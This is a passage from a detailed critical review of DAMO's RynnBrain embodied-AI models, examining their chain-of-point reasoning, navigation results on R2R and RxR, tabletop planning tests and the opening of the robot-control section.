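Thinking also lowered the scores of both Qwen models. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 82.9 to 56.7 on affordance points, below the score of about 69 expected from always pointing at the centre of a valid frame. It probably scored zero on many questions because it chose an invalid frame or because the scoring program could not read its answer. If so, its score is weak evidence about the quality of its reasoning. GPT-5.2's scores are identical in both comparisons, which suggests that DAMO ran it once and reused the results.

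The seven-point gain on trajectories is the best evidence that the extra training helped, but that training changed several things at once. It taught the model to write out its reasoning, added more examples, included questions where a model had picked the wrong frame, and used rewards based on the test's own distance measure. To separate the effect of written reasoning from the rest, DAMO could have trained RynnBrain-8B with the same rewards but without any written reasoning.

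In DAMO's July report, *RynnBrain 1.1*, the new 9B model scored 90.7, 59.6 and 70.0 on the three tests, nearly the same as RynnBrain-CoP. DAMO describes no chain-of-point stage for the new model. However, it is built on a newer base model and its training included some reasoning data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the marks either. It shows that a general model can reach about the same scores without this specialised training.

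### Whether the marks reduce hallucination

Dang and colleagues write that their results prove chain-of-point reasoning "more data-efficient and hallucination-resistant" than reasoning in text alone, but their report lacks the comparison needed to support this. The models they compare with RynnBrain-CoP differ from it in base model and training data as well as in how they reason. For that comparison, they would have to train RynnBrain-8B twice on the same examples, once with the coordinates and once without, using the same reinforcement learning both times. They would then count the invented objects in each model's reasoning and ask both models about objects that are not in the video.

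Better scores on the three tests would not show that the model's reasoning is accurate, because a model can reach the right position after describing things that aren't there. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) found that the accuracy of models' final answers did not track how often they hallucinated in their reasoning. The paper therefore checked each step against the image.

In *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) emphasized the missing comparison with Qwen3-VL-8B, the base model of RynnBrain-8B. They wrote 6,368 reasoning examples in two versions, with and without points, and trained three models on each version. After supervised training, the points improved accuracy on two counting tests by 3.6 and 2.6 percentage points, but made no significant difference on six tests of spatial reasoning, including ERQA, or on three tests of fine detail. After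 reinforcement learning, the gains on counting remained, but the models that wrote points did worse on three of the spatial tests, by 1.7 to 5.5 percentage points.

These tests measure accuracy and do not count hallucinations. In most of them, the answer is a word, a number or an option, while RynnBrain-CoP has to give a position. An earlier box may help more when the answer is a position, as it seems to in the pillow example.

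Yan and colleagues also tested whether models use the coordinates they write. Each time a model wrote coordinates, the researchers replaced them with random ones and let the model continue. This changed the accuracy of four open models on two spatial tests by less than one percentage point. On a counting test, two of the four lost about three points.

The wording of the training examples affected how much a model relied on its marks. When Yan and colleagues added coordinates after an object's name, random positions lowered accuracy on one spatial test by 1.6 points. When the examples told the model to look at the coordinates, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, and the model also counted better. DAMO's examples use the weaker format, with coordinates after the name. RynnBrain-CoP's weights are public, so anyone could run the same test on it.

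The results from *iVGR* bear more directly on hallucination. Zhang and colleagues prompted two models trained to reason with marks, DeepEyes and TreeVGR, to reason both with and without them. DeepEyes crops parts of the picture for a closer look, and TreeVGR writes bounding boxes. One of the tests was POPE, which detects invented objects through questions about whether a given object is in a picture. Both models scored higher without marks. DeepEyes scored 89.2 without them and 87.7 with them, and TreeVGR scored 88.4 without them and 87.3 with them.

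Both models still beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an unmodified general model, which scored 86.3. Learning to mark positions may therefore help a model even if writing the marks while answering does not, though the extra training could have helped in other ways.

Studies disagree on whether training a model on positions reduces hallucination. In *PostAlign* (2025), training a model to output boxes alone did not improve its POPE score, but training it to write captions containing boxes improved it moderately. The second format is more like DAMO's. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, found little or no effect when models described pictures freely. They argue that yes-or-no questions such as POPE's are a poor measure of what a model invents when it writes at length, as RynnBrain-CoP does.

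Marks seem most useful for things that are hard to identify in words. Yan and colleagues trained models to follow one wire through a tangle. Models that wrote coordinates succeeded 69.3% of the time, compared with 24.4% for those that described positions in text. When the researchers added labels to the picture, text worked better. In a harder test with piles of toy bricks, where most answers were points, a model trained to write coordinates scored 82.9 and one trained to reason in text scored 61.2.

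This suggests that marks would help a robot most when it has to pick one screw from a heap or keep track of which identical parts it has already counted. They would help less with a patterned pillow at the end of a sofa, which is easy to describe in words. Dang and colleagues list counting among RynnBrain-CoP's strengths, and Yan and colleagues' results make a gain in counting plausible, but DAMO published no counting score for the model.

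Marks make some errors easier to catch, even when they do not improve the answer. A simple program could check whether a path starts inside the box around the object to be moved, and it would reject the chopsticks answer before the arm moved.

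## RynnBrain-Nav: following directions in simulated houses

RynnBrain-Nav-8B reads a description of a route and steers a robot along it with a single camera, one small movement at a time. In simulated houses that were not in its training data, it completed 58.6% of the routes in the R2R benchmark and 56.1% in the harder RxR benchmark. Both scores were the best in DAMO's table, which left out a one-camera model from 2025 that did better. The strongest evidence for RynnBrain is that it completed more routes than plain Qwen3-VL after both received the same navigation training.

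### Thirty centimetres at a time

In one R2R instruction that Dang and colleagues give as an example, the robot has to go through a door, cross an overpass and stop on a round white rug. The model receives the written instruction and the current camera image, and outputs one of four commands: move forward 30 centimetres, turn left 15 degrees, turn right 15 degrees, or stop. The simulator carries out the command and returns a new image for the next one. The model has no map or depth sensor. Walking ten metres takes 34 commands and a right-angle turn takes six, so a route of that length with two such turns takes nearly 50.

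Both benchmarks use 3D scans of real buildings, which the robot explores in a simulator called Habitat. R2R (Room-to-Room) has English instructions and routes that average ten metres. RxR (Room-Across-Room) has routes that average 15 metres and much more detailed instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. One RxR example is more than 200 words long and leads past a table with 12 drawers, between a chair and a coffee table, and down a winding staircase. The test sets for unseen houses contain 1,839 runs for R2R and 11,006 for RxR, according to *Verify then Steer* (2026).

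### A route as a conversation

DAMO took its training format from an earlier navigation model, described in *StreamVLN* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025). The format is a dialogue in which each camera image is a message to the model and each command is the model's reply. For the tenth command, the model's input contains the instruction, the nine earlier images with their commands, and the new image.

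This format saves time because the computer can store its intermediate results for the earlier turns and process only the new image. Wei and colleagues found that this removes over 99% of the time spent reading the input. However, the stored results take up more memory with every turn, reaching about 5 gigabytes for 2,000 tokens in their system. StreamVLN therefore keeps only the latest turns in full, plus a thinned-out selection of older images.

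Dang and colleagues do not say whether RynnBrain-Nav does the same, but at 300 tokens per image, its training limit of 16,384 tokens fits only about 54 images. An average RxR route takes 50 forward steps, not counting turns, so on longer routes the software must shrink the images or leave some out.

DAMO trained RynnBrain-Nav on 450,000 clips from R2R, RxR and EnvDrop, an extension of R2R, all set in 60 scanned buildings. It added 300,000 samples from the ScaleVLN dataset for more varied scenery. StreamVLN had used the same data mix with a different base model.

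### Learning from its own wrong turns

These clips show a robot on the correct route, so a model trained on them alone learns little about recovering from mistakes. Mistakes are common on long routes. If each command has a 98% chance of being right, the chance of getting 50 right is 36%. After one wrong turn, the robot may see a wardrobe from a side that no training clip showed.

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", fills this gap. The trained model attempts the training routes by itself and sometimes goes wrong. At the places it reaches, a program with access to the map finds the shortest path to the goal and records the correct next command. Developers add these corrections to the original data and train the model again. For StreamVLN, a path-finding tool in Habitat supplied the corrections, and one round produced 240,000 samples.

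DAMO repeated the process several times. Success rose from 50.6% to 56.4% after the first round and to 58.5% after the second, but a third round added almost nothing. Reinforcement learning may overcome this plateau. In *Revisiting Topological Graphs for Macro Action based Closed-loop Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a different navigation model scored 65.1% on R2R after DAgger and 68.1% after reinforcement learning.

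### What counts as arriving

A run succeeds if the model gives the stop command less than three metres from the goal, measured along a path the robot could walk. Oracle success only requires the robot to come within three metres of the goal at some point, even if it then walks on. Navigation error is the distance to the goal when the run ends.

Success weighted by path length (SPL) also takes detours into account:

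SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the distance the robot covered. Take three runs with a shortest path of ten metres each:

| Distance covered | Stopped at the goal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Yes | 1.0 |
| 12.5 m | Yes | 10 ÷ 12.5 = 0.8 |
| 11 m | No | 0 |

The success rate is 67%, and SPL is 1.8 ÷ 3 = 60%.

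Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW) measures how closely the robot kept to the described route. It pairs points on the robot's path with points on the route, in order, and adds up the distances between them. The Fréchet distance in DAMO's trajectory test, by contrast, depends only on the largest gap. The nDTW score is exp(−D/3n), where D is the sum in metres and n is the number of points on the route. A robot that walked one metre to the side of the route throughout would score exp(−1/3), or about 72%.

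A run can succeed and still have a low nDTW. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra entered a bedroom, went back to the kitchen and then found the right bedroom. It stopped 0.7 metres from the goal, but the run's nDTW was only 27.5%.

### Scores in unseen houses

These are the main results from DAMO's comparison. ETPNav and ScaleVLN had more input data than the other models, with a panoramic view, depth measurements and a record of the robot's own movement.

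| Model | R2R success | R2R oracle success | R2R SPL | R2R error | RxR success | RxR SPL | RxR nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | 58.6 | 71.6 | 49.6 | 4.92 m | 56.1 | 49.6 | 59.6 |
| StreamVLN | 56.9 | 64.2 | 51.9 | 4.98 m | 52.9 | 46.0 | 61.9 |
| NaVILA | 54.0 | 62.5 | 49.0 | 5.22 m | 49.3 | 44.0 | 58.5 |
| ETPNav | 57.0 | 65.0 | 49.0 | 4.71 m | 54.7 | 44.8 | 61.9 |
| ScaleVLN | 55.0 | – | 51.0 | 4.80 m | – | – | – |

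RynnBrain-Nav has the highest success rate on both benchmarks, but the margins are small. On R2R it leads ETPNav by 1.6 points, or about 30 of the 1,839 runs. Chance would produce roughly that difference between two equally good models. StreamVLN takes more direct routes on R2R, and both StreamVLN and ETPNav follow the described path more closely on RxR.

Dang and colleagues say RynnBrain-Nav has the lowest navigation error on R2R, at 4.92 metres, but the paper's table shows that ETPNav and ScaleVLN both end closer to the goal. They make the same claim for RxR, again giving 4.92 metres, although the table lists 6.20 for RynnBrain-Nav and 5.64 for ETPNav.

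StreamVLN's scores have also changed. Wei and colleagues now report 54.4% success and an nDTW of 63.7 on RxR, which cuts RynnBrain-Nav's lead in success from 3.2 points to 1.7 and widens its deficit in nDTW from 2.3 points to 4.1.

DAMO's table also omits stronger competitors. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) lists DualVLN, a one-camera model from 2025, with 64.3% success on R2R and 61.4% on RxR. Both scores are more than five points above RynnBrain-Nav's. Dang and colleagues' claim of "state-of-the-art results" on these benchmarks was therefore already wrong when they published it in February 2026.

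### Reaching the goal and walking on

RynnBrain-Nav came within three metres of the goal in 71.6% of the R2R runs but stopped there in only 58.6%. This 13-point gap accounts for nearly a third of its failures. The same gap is about seven points for StreamVLN and eight for ETPNav. Dang and colleagues conclude that their model is good at finding the right area but often fails to stop in the right place.

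Part of the difficulty may be that stopping is rare in the training data. A route of 50 commands contains 49 movements and one stop, so the model gets far fewer examples of when to stop than of how to move.

Detours could also widen the gap, because a robot that takes a longer route passes more places and will sometimes pass the goal by accident. The average path efficiency of successful runs, calculated as SPL divided by the success rate, is 85% for RynnBrain-Nav and 91% for StreamVLN. Some of RynnBrain-Nav's high oracle success may therefore come from longer routes.

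Qwen-RobotNav-8B, a model of the same size from Alibaba's Qwen team and also built on Qwen3-VL, is much better at stopping at the goal. With one camera, its oracle success is 72.7%, almost the same as RynnBrain-Nav's, but it completes more of the routes, 65.7%. It predicts a path of eight points instead of single commands. The team removed more than half of the forward steps from part of its training data while keeping every stop, and added examples of slowing down within 1.5 metres of the goal. Its training also differed in many other ways, so these changes may not fully explain the better results.

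### The same training for Qwen3-VL and RynnBrain

To measure what embodied pretraining contributes, Dang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL and RynnBrain models of several sizes on the same navigation data, without DAgger, and tested them on R2R. RynnBrain did better at every size. At 2B, its success rate was 7.2 points higher, which is about 130 more successful runs and far more than chance would explain. Its SPL was 7.6 points higher.

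This is better evidence than the comparison with StreamVLN, because both models started from the same design and received the same navigation training. The gain is also plausible because RynnBrain's earlier training included questions about how many degrees to turn to face an object and how far apart things are, and a robot has to make similar judgements on every route.

The comparison does not show whether RynnBrain's advantage over plain Qwen3-VL would survive more navigation training. Two rounds of DAgger added 7.9 points to RynnBrain-Nav, slightly more than embodied pretraining added at the 2B size. DAgger might help plain Qwen3-VL even more, since a weaker model makes more mistakes to learn from, but DAMO did not publish a test of this.

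Qwen-RobotNav suggests that a lot of navigation data can make up for the lack of pretraining like RynnBrain's. The Qwen team trained plain Qwen3-VL on 15.6 million samples, 5.6 million of them for following instructions. With one camera, the 8B model reached 73.4% on RxR, 17 points above RynnBrain-Nav. So RynnBrain's pretraining may be most useful to developers who have little navigation data.

Both model families navigated better at 8B than at 2B, but the 30B mixture-of-experts models did not outperform the 8B ones. Dang and colleagues suggest that the mixture-of-experts design may not suit navigation or may need a different training method. The 30B models have only 3 billion active parameters, so they would also fall short if navigation depends more on computation per step than on stored knowledge.

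### Two walks through a real building

Dang and colleagues also show RynnBrain-Nav following two instructions in a real indoor space. In one, it heads towards a black chair, turns left, passes a whiteboard and stops at a red fire hydrant. In the other, it leaves a room, passes a white desk and stops in front of vending machines.

The examples show that the model can work with real camera images as well as simulated ones. The team does not state how many routes it tried or how many failed, so the success rate is unknown. Both routes end at large, distinctive objects, which probably makes the stopping point easier to identify.

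A model that scores well in a simulator can do much worse on a real robot. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 80% of simulated R2R routes but only 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on a real wheeled robot. The real trials were a different task, and the model had example runs to study beforehand only in the simulator.

### R2R and RxR in late 2026

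The organisers retired the official test server in January 2026 and now recommend the unseen-house routes for comparisons, according to *PoseVLN* (2026). The goals of these routes are public, so developers can run the test as often as they like and choose the settings that score best.

Several specialised models have since passed RynnBrain-Nav:

| Model | View | R2R success | RxR success |
|---|---|---|---|
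| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | One camera | 58.6 | 56.1 |
| PoseVLN | – | 64.6 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | One camera | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | One camera | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | Panoramic | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| Robostral Navigate | – | 77.4 | – |

As of 12 October 2026, the best published results from specialised models were 77.4% for Robostral Navigate and 76.5% for Qwen-RobotNav. Qwen-RobotNav, part of Alibaba's Qwen-Robot family, beats RynnBrain-Nav even at half its size.

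GPT-6 Astra has done better without any navigation-specific training. Dai and colleagues gave it one camera and 100 R2R routes, and it completed an average of 81.3% of them over three attempts. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), it completed 39 of 50 routes on R2R and 46 of 50 on RxR. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports 82% on RxR under the normal step limit, and 88% on R2R and 90% on RxR with ten times that limit.

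*How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) reports a much less favourable result, with the model completing only 52% of 50 R2R routes. Chance could easily shift a result from so few routes by seven points, but not by the nearly 30 that separate it from the score Dai and colleagues found. The studies also used different routes and different limits on the model's actions.

The highest RxR scores are nearing the maximum possible. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) found that the goal was unreachable in 99 of the 3,669 English runs on its map of walkable space, so even a perfect model would score 97.3% with that map.

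Small models are still faster. Dai and colleagues allowed GPT-6 Astra up to 40 minutes per route. Qwen-RobotNav-4B, running on a computer carried by a robot dog, plans its next eight waypoints in about a fifth of a second.

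## RynnBrain-Plan: fruit sorting and household tasks, in tests and demonstrations

RynnBrain-Plan breaks a request such as "tidy up the desktop" into single steps for a robot or a person to carry out. DAMO made it by further training the general 8B and 30B models on 300 demonstrations of tabletop jobs. In tests where a person carried out the steps, the 8B version completed an average of 75% of the subtasks and the 30B version 84%. The 30B version beat Gemini 3 Pro in almost every test, but DAMO does not report training Gemini on these jobs. According to launch coverage, a robot can also pause a task, do another and then resume the first, but DAMO has published no test of this.

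### One sentence per step

As in the earlier apple-and-bowl example, the planner writes only the next step, then receives new images after a robot or a person carries it out. DAMO prompts it to write each step as one complete sentence that includes positions. The planner marks an object with a box, and marks the spot to grasp and the place to put something down with a single point each.

Dang and colleagues give a three-step example in which a robot has to open a fridge and get a drink:

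| Step | Box around the object | Spot to act on | Place to put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | (405, 14) to (805, 480) | (420, 350) | – |
| Pick up the drink | (851, 358) to (890, 601) | (870, 390) | – |
| Put the drink down | (804, 250) to (905, 470) | – | (330, 890) |

The sentences in this example do not name the objects. The first one means "open this point of this box with the left arm", so the controller needs the coordinates to identify what to open. The point is close to the left edge of the box, where a fridge could have its handle. The box around the drink changes between the second and third steps because the view has changed, so a position is valid only for the image in which the planner marked it.

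Each step is one basic action, such as opening, picking up or placing, so moving a pen into a holder takes two steps. The plan marks where to put an object with a single point, which doesn't show the controller which way a fork should face. The mention of a left arm fits DAMO's training prompt, which describes the model as planning for a robot with two arms. The prompt's rules don't cover what to write when the job is finished, so the model has to learn that from the demonstrations, or someone else has to decide when to stop.

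### The dialogue as a record of earlier steps

In RynnBrain's pretraining, each planning sample from public robot recordings contains one request and one step. For RynnBrain-Plan, DAMO switched to multi-turn dialogues like those it used for navigation, but with sentences of the plan in place of movement commands. The planner's input therefore includes its own earlier sentences as well as the earlier frames.

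The earlier frames show what the table looked like, and the sentences add the planner's goals at the time. For example, the sentences can show whether the planner put a cup near the edge of the table for the first guest or the cup was there from the start, which a single image can't show.

DAMO marked positions only in the last frame of each turn. This teaches the planner to point at things in the current view, where the controller can act on them, and to use earlier turns to track progress.

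A weakness of this record is that it lists the steps the planner output, whether or not they succeeded. If the gripper drops a cup on the way to the table, the planner's last sentence still places the cup beside the plate, and the planner has to detect from the new frames that the cup is on the floor.

DAMO collected 100 expert demonstrations each for sorting fruit, tidying a desk and laying out tableware. That is far fewer than the 160,000 planning samples in pretraining, though a ten-step demonstration gives the model ten sentences to learn from. Dang and colleagues conclude that a few hundred samples are enough for "robust long-horizon planning", where "long-horizon" refers to jobs with many steps.

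### What the videos show

At the launch, DAMO released a video of a robot identifying fruit and putting it in a basket (Sharecast News, 2026). The project page by Dang and colleagues has a "Real-Robot Demos" section and another showing individual skills, but its text does not name a robot or explain what controlled the movements.

Putting fruit in a basket requires little planning. The robot can take the pieces in any order and drop them anywhere in the basket, so a planner with no memory could do it by picking any fruit still on the table. DAMO's measured fruit-sorting test is harder because the fruit has to end up in rows by type.

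The technical report has four sets of pictures of RynnBrain-Plan at work, with captions that explain who or what carried out the steps:

| Example | What moved the objects |
|---|---|
| One step, from a recording in the AgibotWorld collection | Nothing; the model only predicted the next step |
| Two jobs with several steps | A person with a hand-held gripper |
| One job with several steps | RynnBrain-VLA, controlling a robot arm |

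The AgibotWorld example uses an existing recording, so the model's answer can't change what happens next. In the other three, each new image shows the result of the model's previous step, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the job. Dang and colleagues call the first kind of test offline and the second online.

The arm in the last example is a Franka, a make of robot arm common in research laboratories. The same system may have moved the fruit in the launch video, but neither the project page nor the Sharecast report confirms this.

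### Dropping a task and resuming it

Huanqiu and Zhang both reported that a robot running RynnBrain can resume an interrupted task because it remembers the state the task was in when it stopped. Liu does not mention this ability in Alibaba's English announcement.

The dialogue format could let the planner resume an interrupted task. Suppose a robot has laid two of four places at a table when someone asks it to clear away some pens. If the software adds this request to the same conversation, the planner still has the original instruction and what it wrote about the first two places. When the person later asks it to finish laying the table, it can work out which two places are left. It also needs new images, because someone may have moved a plate.

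This depends partly on the software around the model. If the software starts a new conversation for the pens and discards the old one, the planner loses its record of the table. Long interruptions also fill up the model's input. Sentences take up far less space than images, so an engineer could keep the old sentences and drop most of the old frames, but the planner may not have been trained on that kind of input.

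DAMO's tests did not measure whether the planner can resume an interrupted job. Each run had a single goal from start to finish, and Dang and colleagues describe no interruptions in the tests or demonstrations. The tests do show that the planner can keep track of one job over many steps, which it would also need to do when resuming a job.

It would be easy to test directly how well the robot resumes an interrupted job. Testers would give it another job halfway through some of the runs, then ask it to return to the first. They would compare the share of subtasks it completed with the share in uninterrupted runs.

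A planner could resume laying a half-laid table without remembering anything, because it could see what was missing. A better test of memory would be to put one spoonful of sugar into each of three cups of tea. Once the sugar dissolves, the sweetened cups look the same as the others, so the planner has to remember which ones it has done.

### Four jobs with a person as the controller

To test planning separately from movement, DAMO had a person carry out the planned steps with a Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a hand-held gripper that other researchers developed for recording demonstrations without a robot. Dang and colleagues treat the person as a fully reliable controller, so they attribute failures to the planner.

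They tested four jobs at three levels of difficulty. RynnBrain-Plan had trained on the first three jobs but not on clearing a table.

| Job | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting fruit | Rows by type | Rows on either side of a mug | The same, without moving the fruit in a bowl |
| Tidying a desk | Thin pens in a holder, red and black thick pens in order, no trash | Adds a blue thick pen and used paper cups | Same instruction as medium |
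| Laying tableware | Three people | Three people, cups on the right | Four people, cups on the right |
| Clearing a table | 6 objects | 9 objects | 11 objects |

For fruit sorting, the easy instruction asks for the fruit on the table to be put into rows, one for each type. The medium version adds that the rows should go on either side of the mug, and the hard version also forbids moving the fruit in the bowl. In the hard version, the planner has to move the fruits on the table but leave those in the bowl, even though they may look the same.

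Each model did every job five times at each level, for 60 runs in total. Trained annotators scored the runs by task progress, which is the percentage of subtasks completed by the end. A run in which the robot completes eight of ten subtasks scores 80.

An average of 80 can therefore mean that four runs were perfect and one failed completely, or that each of the five runs left a fifth of the work undone. The average reaches 100 only if the planner finishes the whole job in every run.

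The measure also does not deduct points for unnecessary or forbidden moves. In the hard fruit test, a planner could take an apple out of the bowl and still get full marks for the rows, unless the annotators counted leaving the bowl alone as a subtask. Dang and colleagues do not list the subtasks.

### The scores

DAMO trained two versions of each model. The multi-turn version learned from complete dialogues and is the normal RynnBrain-Plan. The single-turn version learned only from separate steps, without the earlier conversation. The table shows task progress in per cent:

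| Job | Level | 8B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn | 30B, single-turn | 30B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting fruit | Easy | 72 | 100 | 75 | 85 |
| Sorting fruit | Medium | 20 | 100 | 30 | 91 |
| Sorting fruit | Hard | 0 | 75 | 0 | 62 |
| Tidying a desk | Easy | 60 | 100 | 58 | 84 |
| Tidying a desk | Medium | 0 | 41 | 10 | 92 |
| Tidying a desk | Hard | 0 | 55 | 0 | 75 |
| Laying tableware | Easy | 34 | 92 | 28 | 95 |
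| Laying tableware | Medium | 0 | 61 | 0 | 62 |
| Laying tableware | Hard | 0 | 78 | 0 | 75 |
| Clearing a table (untrained) | Easy | 90 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Clearing a table (untrained) | Medium | 0 | 71 | 0 | 90 |
| Clearing a table (untrained) | Hard | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| **Average** | | **23** | **75** | **25** | **84** |

With multi-turn training, the 8B model sorts fruit better than the 30B model at all three levels. Across the three trained jobs, the 8B model averages 78 and the 30B model averages 80. The 8B model finished the whole job more often, in at least 20 of its 60 runs, compared with at least 10 for the 30B model.

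The larger model's advantage comes mainly from clearing the table, where it averages 97 against 67. Dang and colleagues attribute this to an "emergent capacity to handle complex, unseen constraints". Most of the gap comes from the hard level, where the scores are 100 and 30, so the evidence for the claim is largely five runs per model of one task.

The table-clearing task is new, but many of its objects are familiar. Pens, a pen holder and trash also appear in the desk instructions, and cups appear in the tableware instructions. The planner has to work out where everything goes, because the instruction is only "Bus the table". Its success shows that it can apply what it has learned to a vaguer request with familiar objects, though unfamiliar kitchen utensils would be a harder test.

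The desk task is the least novel, because one of DAMO's sample training prompts contains nearly the same instruction as the test, including the red, black and blue order for the thick pens.

Five runs per test are too few to settle small differences. If the share of subtasks completed typically varies by 30 points from run to run, the uncertainty in an average of five runs is:

30 ÷ √5 ≈ 13 points

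It is about 19 points for the difference between two such averages. So the 8B model's 13-point lead on hard fruit sorting could easily be chance, but the 30B model's 70-point lead on hard table clearing is unlikely to be. Dang and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied.

The difficulty levels are also unreliable, since both models score higher on the hard tableware test than on the medium one. The instructions differ only in the number of people, which rises from three to four and adds more subtasks of the same kind. Suppose each person gets a plate and a cup, and the planner misplaces one cup in every run. It would complete five of six subtasks for three people (83%) and seven of eight for four (88%), so the same mistake would lower the score less on the hard test.

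The medium and hard instructions for the desk task are identical, although Dang and colleagues write that the instructions become more complex with each level. Either only the arrangement of the desk changed, or their report contains the wrong instruction for one of the levels.

### How much the dialogue history helped

Multi-turn training raised the average from 23 to 75 for the 8B model and from 25 to 84 for the 30B model. Dang and colleagues conclude that a model without the history loses track of what it has done.

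This is plausible for jobs with many steps. A planner with no record of which row it started for the apples may start a second one, or move a piece of fruit that is already in the right place. The differences are far too large to be due to chance.

The many zeros are harder to explain. A score of 0 means the planner completed no subtasks in five runs. But at the first step, when there is no history yet, a single-turn planner has the same information as a multi-turn one, so it should be able to start correctly.

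The table-clearing scores make this more puzzling. The single-turn models completed 90% and 95% of the subtasks when the table held two forks, two pens, a plate and a pen holder, but none when one more plate and two cups were added. A planner that could handle the first fork on the easy table should usually be able to handle it on the fuller one.

The scoring may have contributed. Annotators counted what was complete at the end, so a planner that kept undoing its own work could score zero. Dang and colleagues do not explain when a run ended, but if runs stopped after the first mistake, an early error could also have prevented credit for all the remaining subtasks.

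The two versions may also have been trained on different data. The report does not specify whether the single-turn version learned from the same demonstrations, cut into separate steps, or from other samples. A cleaner test would use only the multi-turn model and remove its earlier sentences mid-task but keep the images. Outsiders could run this test because RynnBrain-Plan's weights are public. If the scores fell sharply, the earlier sentences would be essential, whereas a slight drop would mean that most of the benefit came from the earlier images or from the training itself.

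### Against Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL

Dang and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B on the four jobs. RynnBrain-Plan-30B did better than both on 11 of the 12 tests. The exception was the medium tableware test, where it scored 62.

On the hard desk test, RynnBrain-Plan-30B completed 75% of the subtasks, while Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B completed almost none. On the hard table-clearing test, RynnBrain-Plan-30B completed all the subtasks, compared with about 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and under 10% for Qwen3-VL-30B.

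The comparison was uneven because RynnBrain-Plan had trained on 100 demonstrations of each of the first three jobs. Dang and colleagues report no such training for Gemini or Qwen3-VL, though they retrained the rival models for their later tests of robot arm control. The planning scores therefore reflect both RynnBrain's embodied pretraining and its training on these jobs.

Huanqiu reported that a few hundred samples were enough for a planner based on RynnBrain to beat Gemini 3 Pro. The scores support this for these four jobs, but plain Qwen3-VL might have improved just as much with the same 300 demonstrations. DAMO compared the two as base models for navigation, where RynnBrain did better, but not for planning.

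Google does not release Gemini's weights, so DAMO could not have trained Gemini in the same way. But DAMO could have put a few complete demonstrations in the prompt to show the expected format and the size of each step. Dang and colleagues also do not say whether Gemini and Qwen3-VL received the record of their earlier steps. If they did not, they had the same disadvantage as the single-turn models.

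Table clearing offers the fairest comparison of the four tasks because no model had been trained on it, although RynnBrain-Plan's training had covered the output format and similar objects. On the hard level, Gemini scored about 60% and the single-turn RynnBrain models scored 0, so RynnBrain's pretraining alone did not make it the better planner.

Gemini's near-zero score on the hard desk test is also suspicious. The instruction in that test is to put the thin pens in the holder and remove the trash. Gemini completed more than half of the subtasks on the hard table-clearing test, which also has pens, a holder and trash but no such directions. Distinguishing thin pens from thick ones may have caused some of its errors on the desk test, but should not have stopped it from removing the trash. As with the single-turn models, the rules for ending or scoring a run may have turned partial success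 into zero.

### What a human controller hides

When a person holds the gripper, failures are more likely to come from planning than from grasping, because pens don't slip out and the arm can reach every part of the table. If the thick pens end up in the wrong order, the planner almost certainly specified the wrong order.

The disadvantage is that a person can compensate for inaccurate positions, for example by picking up the right fruit when the point is slightly beside it. A point on the wrong fruit would still have counted against the planner if the steps were worded like those in the fridge example, because the person then needed the marks to know which object to pick up.

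If the picture shows one metre of table from left to right and the planner's point is 30 units to the side of a pen, the error is three centimetres. A person will still pick up the pen, but a gripper that goes exactly to the point may miss it. High scores in this test therefore do not show that RynnBrain-Plan's positions are accurate enough for a robot, although DAMO presents including positions in the plan as one of the model's main advantages.

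The person also keeps the dialogue history accurate. When the planner's instruction is to put a cup beside a plate, the person puts it there, so the planner's record matches the table. If a robot drops the cup, the record no longer matches, and the planner has to detect this and call for another attempt. The test rarely requires this, and Dang and colleagues report no demonstrations of recovery from a failed grasp.

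With a less reliable controller, the scores are closer to an upper limit. If an arm succeeds in 90% of its pick-and-place movements and a job needs ten of them, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Even a perfect planner would leave most jobs unfinished unless it could recognise failures and try again.

Dang and colleagues write that the test measures the efficiency of planning as well as its accuracy, but they don't report how many steps or how much time each job took. A planner that moves each apple twice to get it to the right row gets the same score as one that moves it once, even though the extra moves take time and give the robot more chances to drop the apple.

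DAMO could have checked the positions without a robot. The images and the planner's sentences from the 60 runs would be enough to determine, for every step, whether the grasp point fell on the right object and whether the placement point was free.

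## RynnBrain-VLA: trials in which the model moves the robot

RynnBrain-VLA controls the robot directly, whereas in most of the tests so far a person or a simulator carried out the model's instructions. DAMO tested it on a single arm in February 2026 and on three larger robots in July, each time comparing it with a policy (a model that chooses a robot's movements) trained in the same way from plain Qwen. In February, RynnBrain-VLA succeeded in 23 of 30 trials and the Qwen policy in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In July, RynnBrain-VLA succeeded in 52 of 60 and the Qwen policy in 36, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

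### Turning noise into movement

RynnBrain-VLA generates a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, all at once, while the general RynnBrain models generate one token at a time. To produce the chunk, RynnBrain-VLA uses flow matching, a method that gradually turns random numbers into movements.

During training, the software takes a chunk from a recorded demonstration and mixes it with noise. If A is the recorded chunk, ε is the noise and τ is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture is:

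A(τ) = (1 − τ)ε + τA

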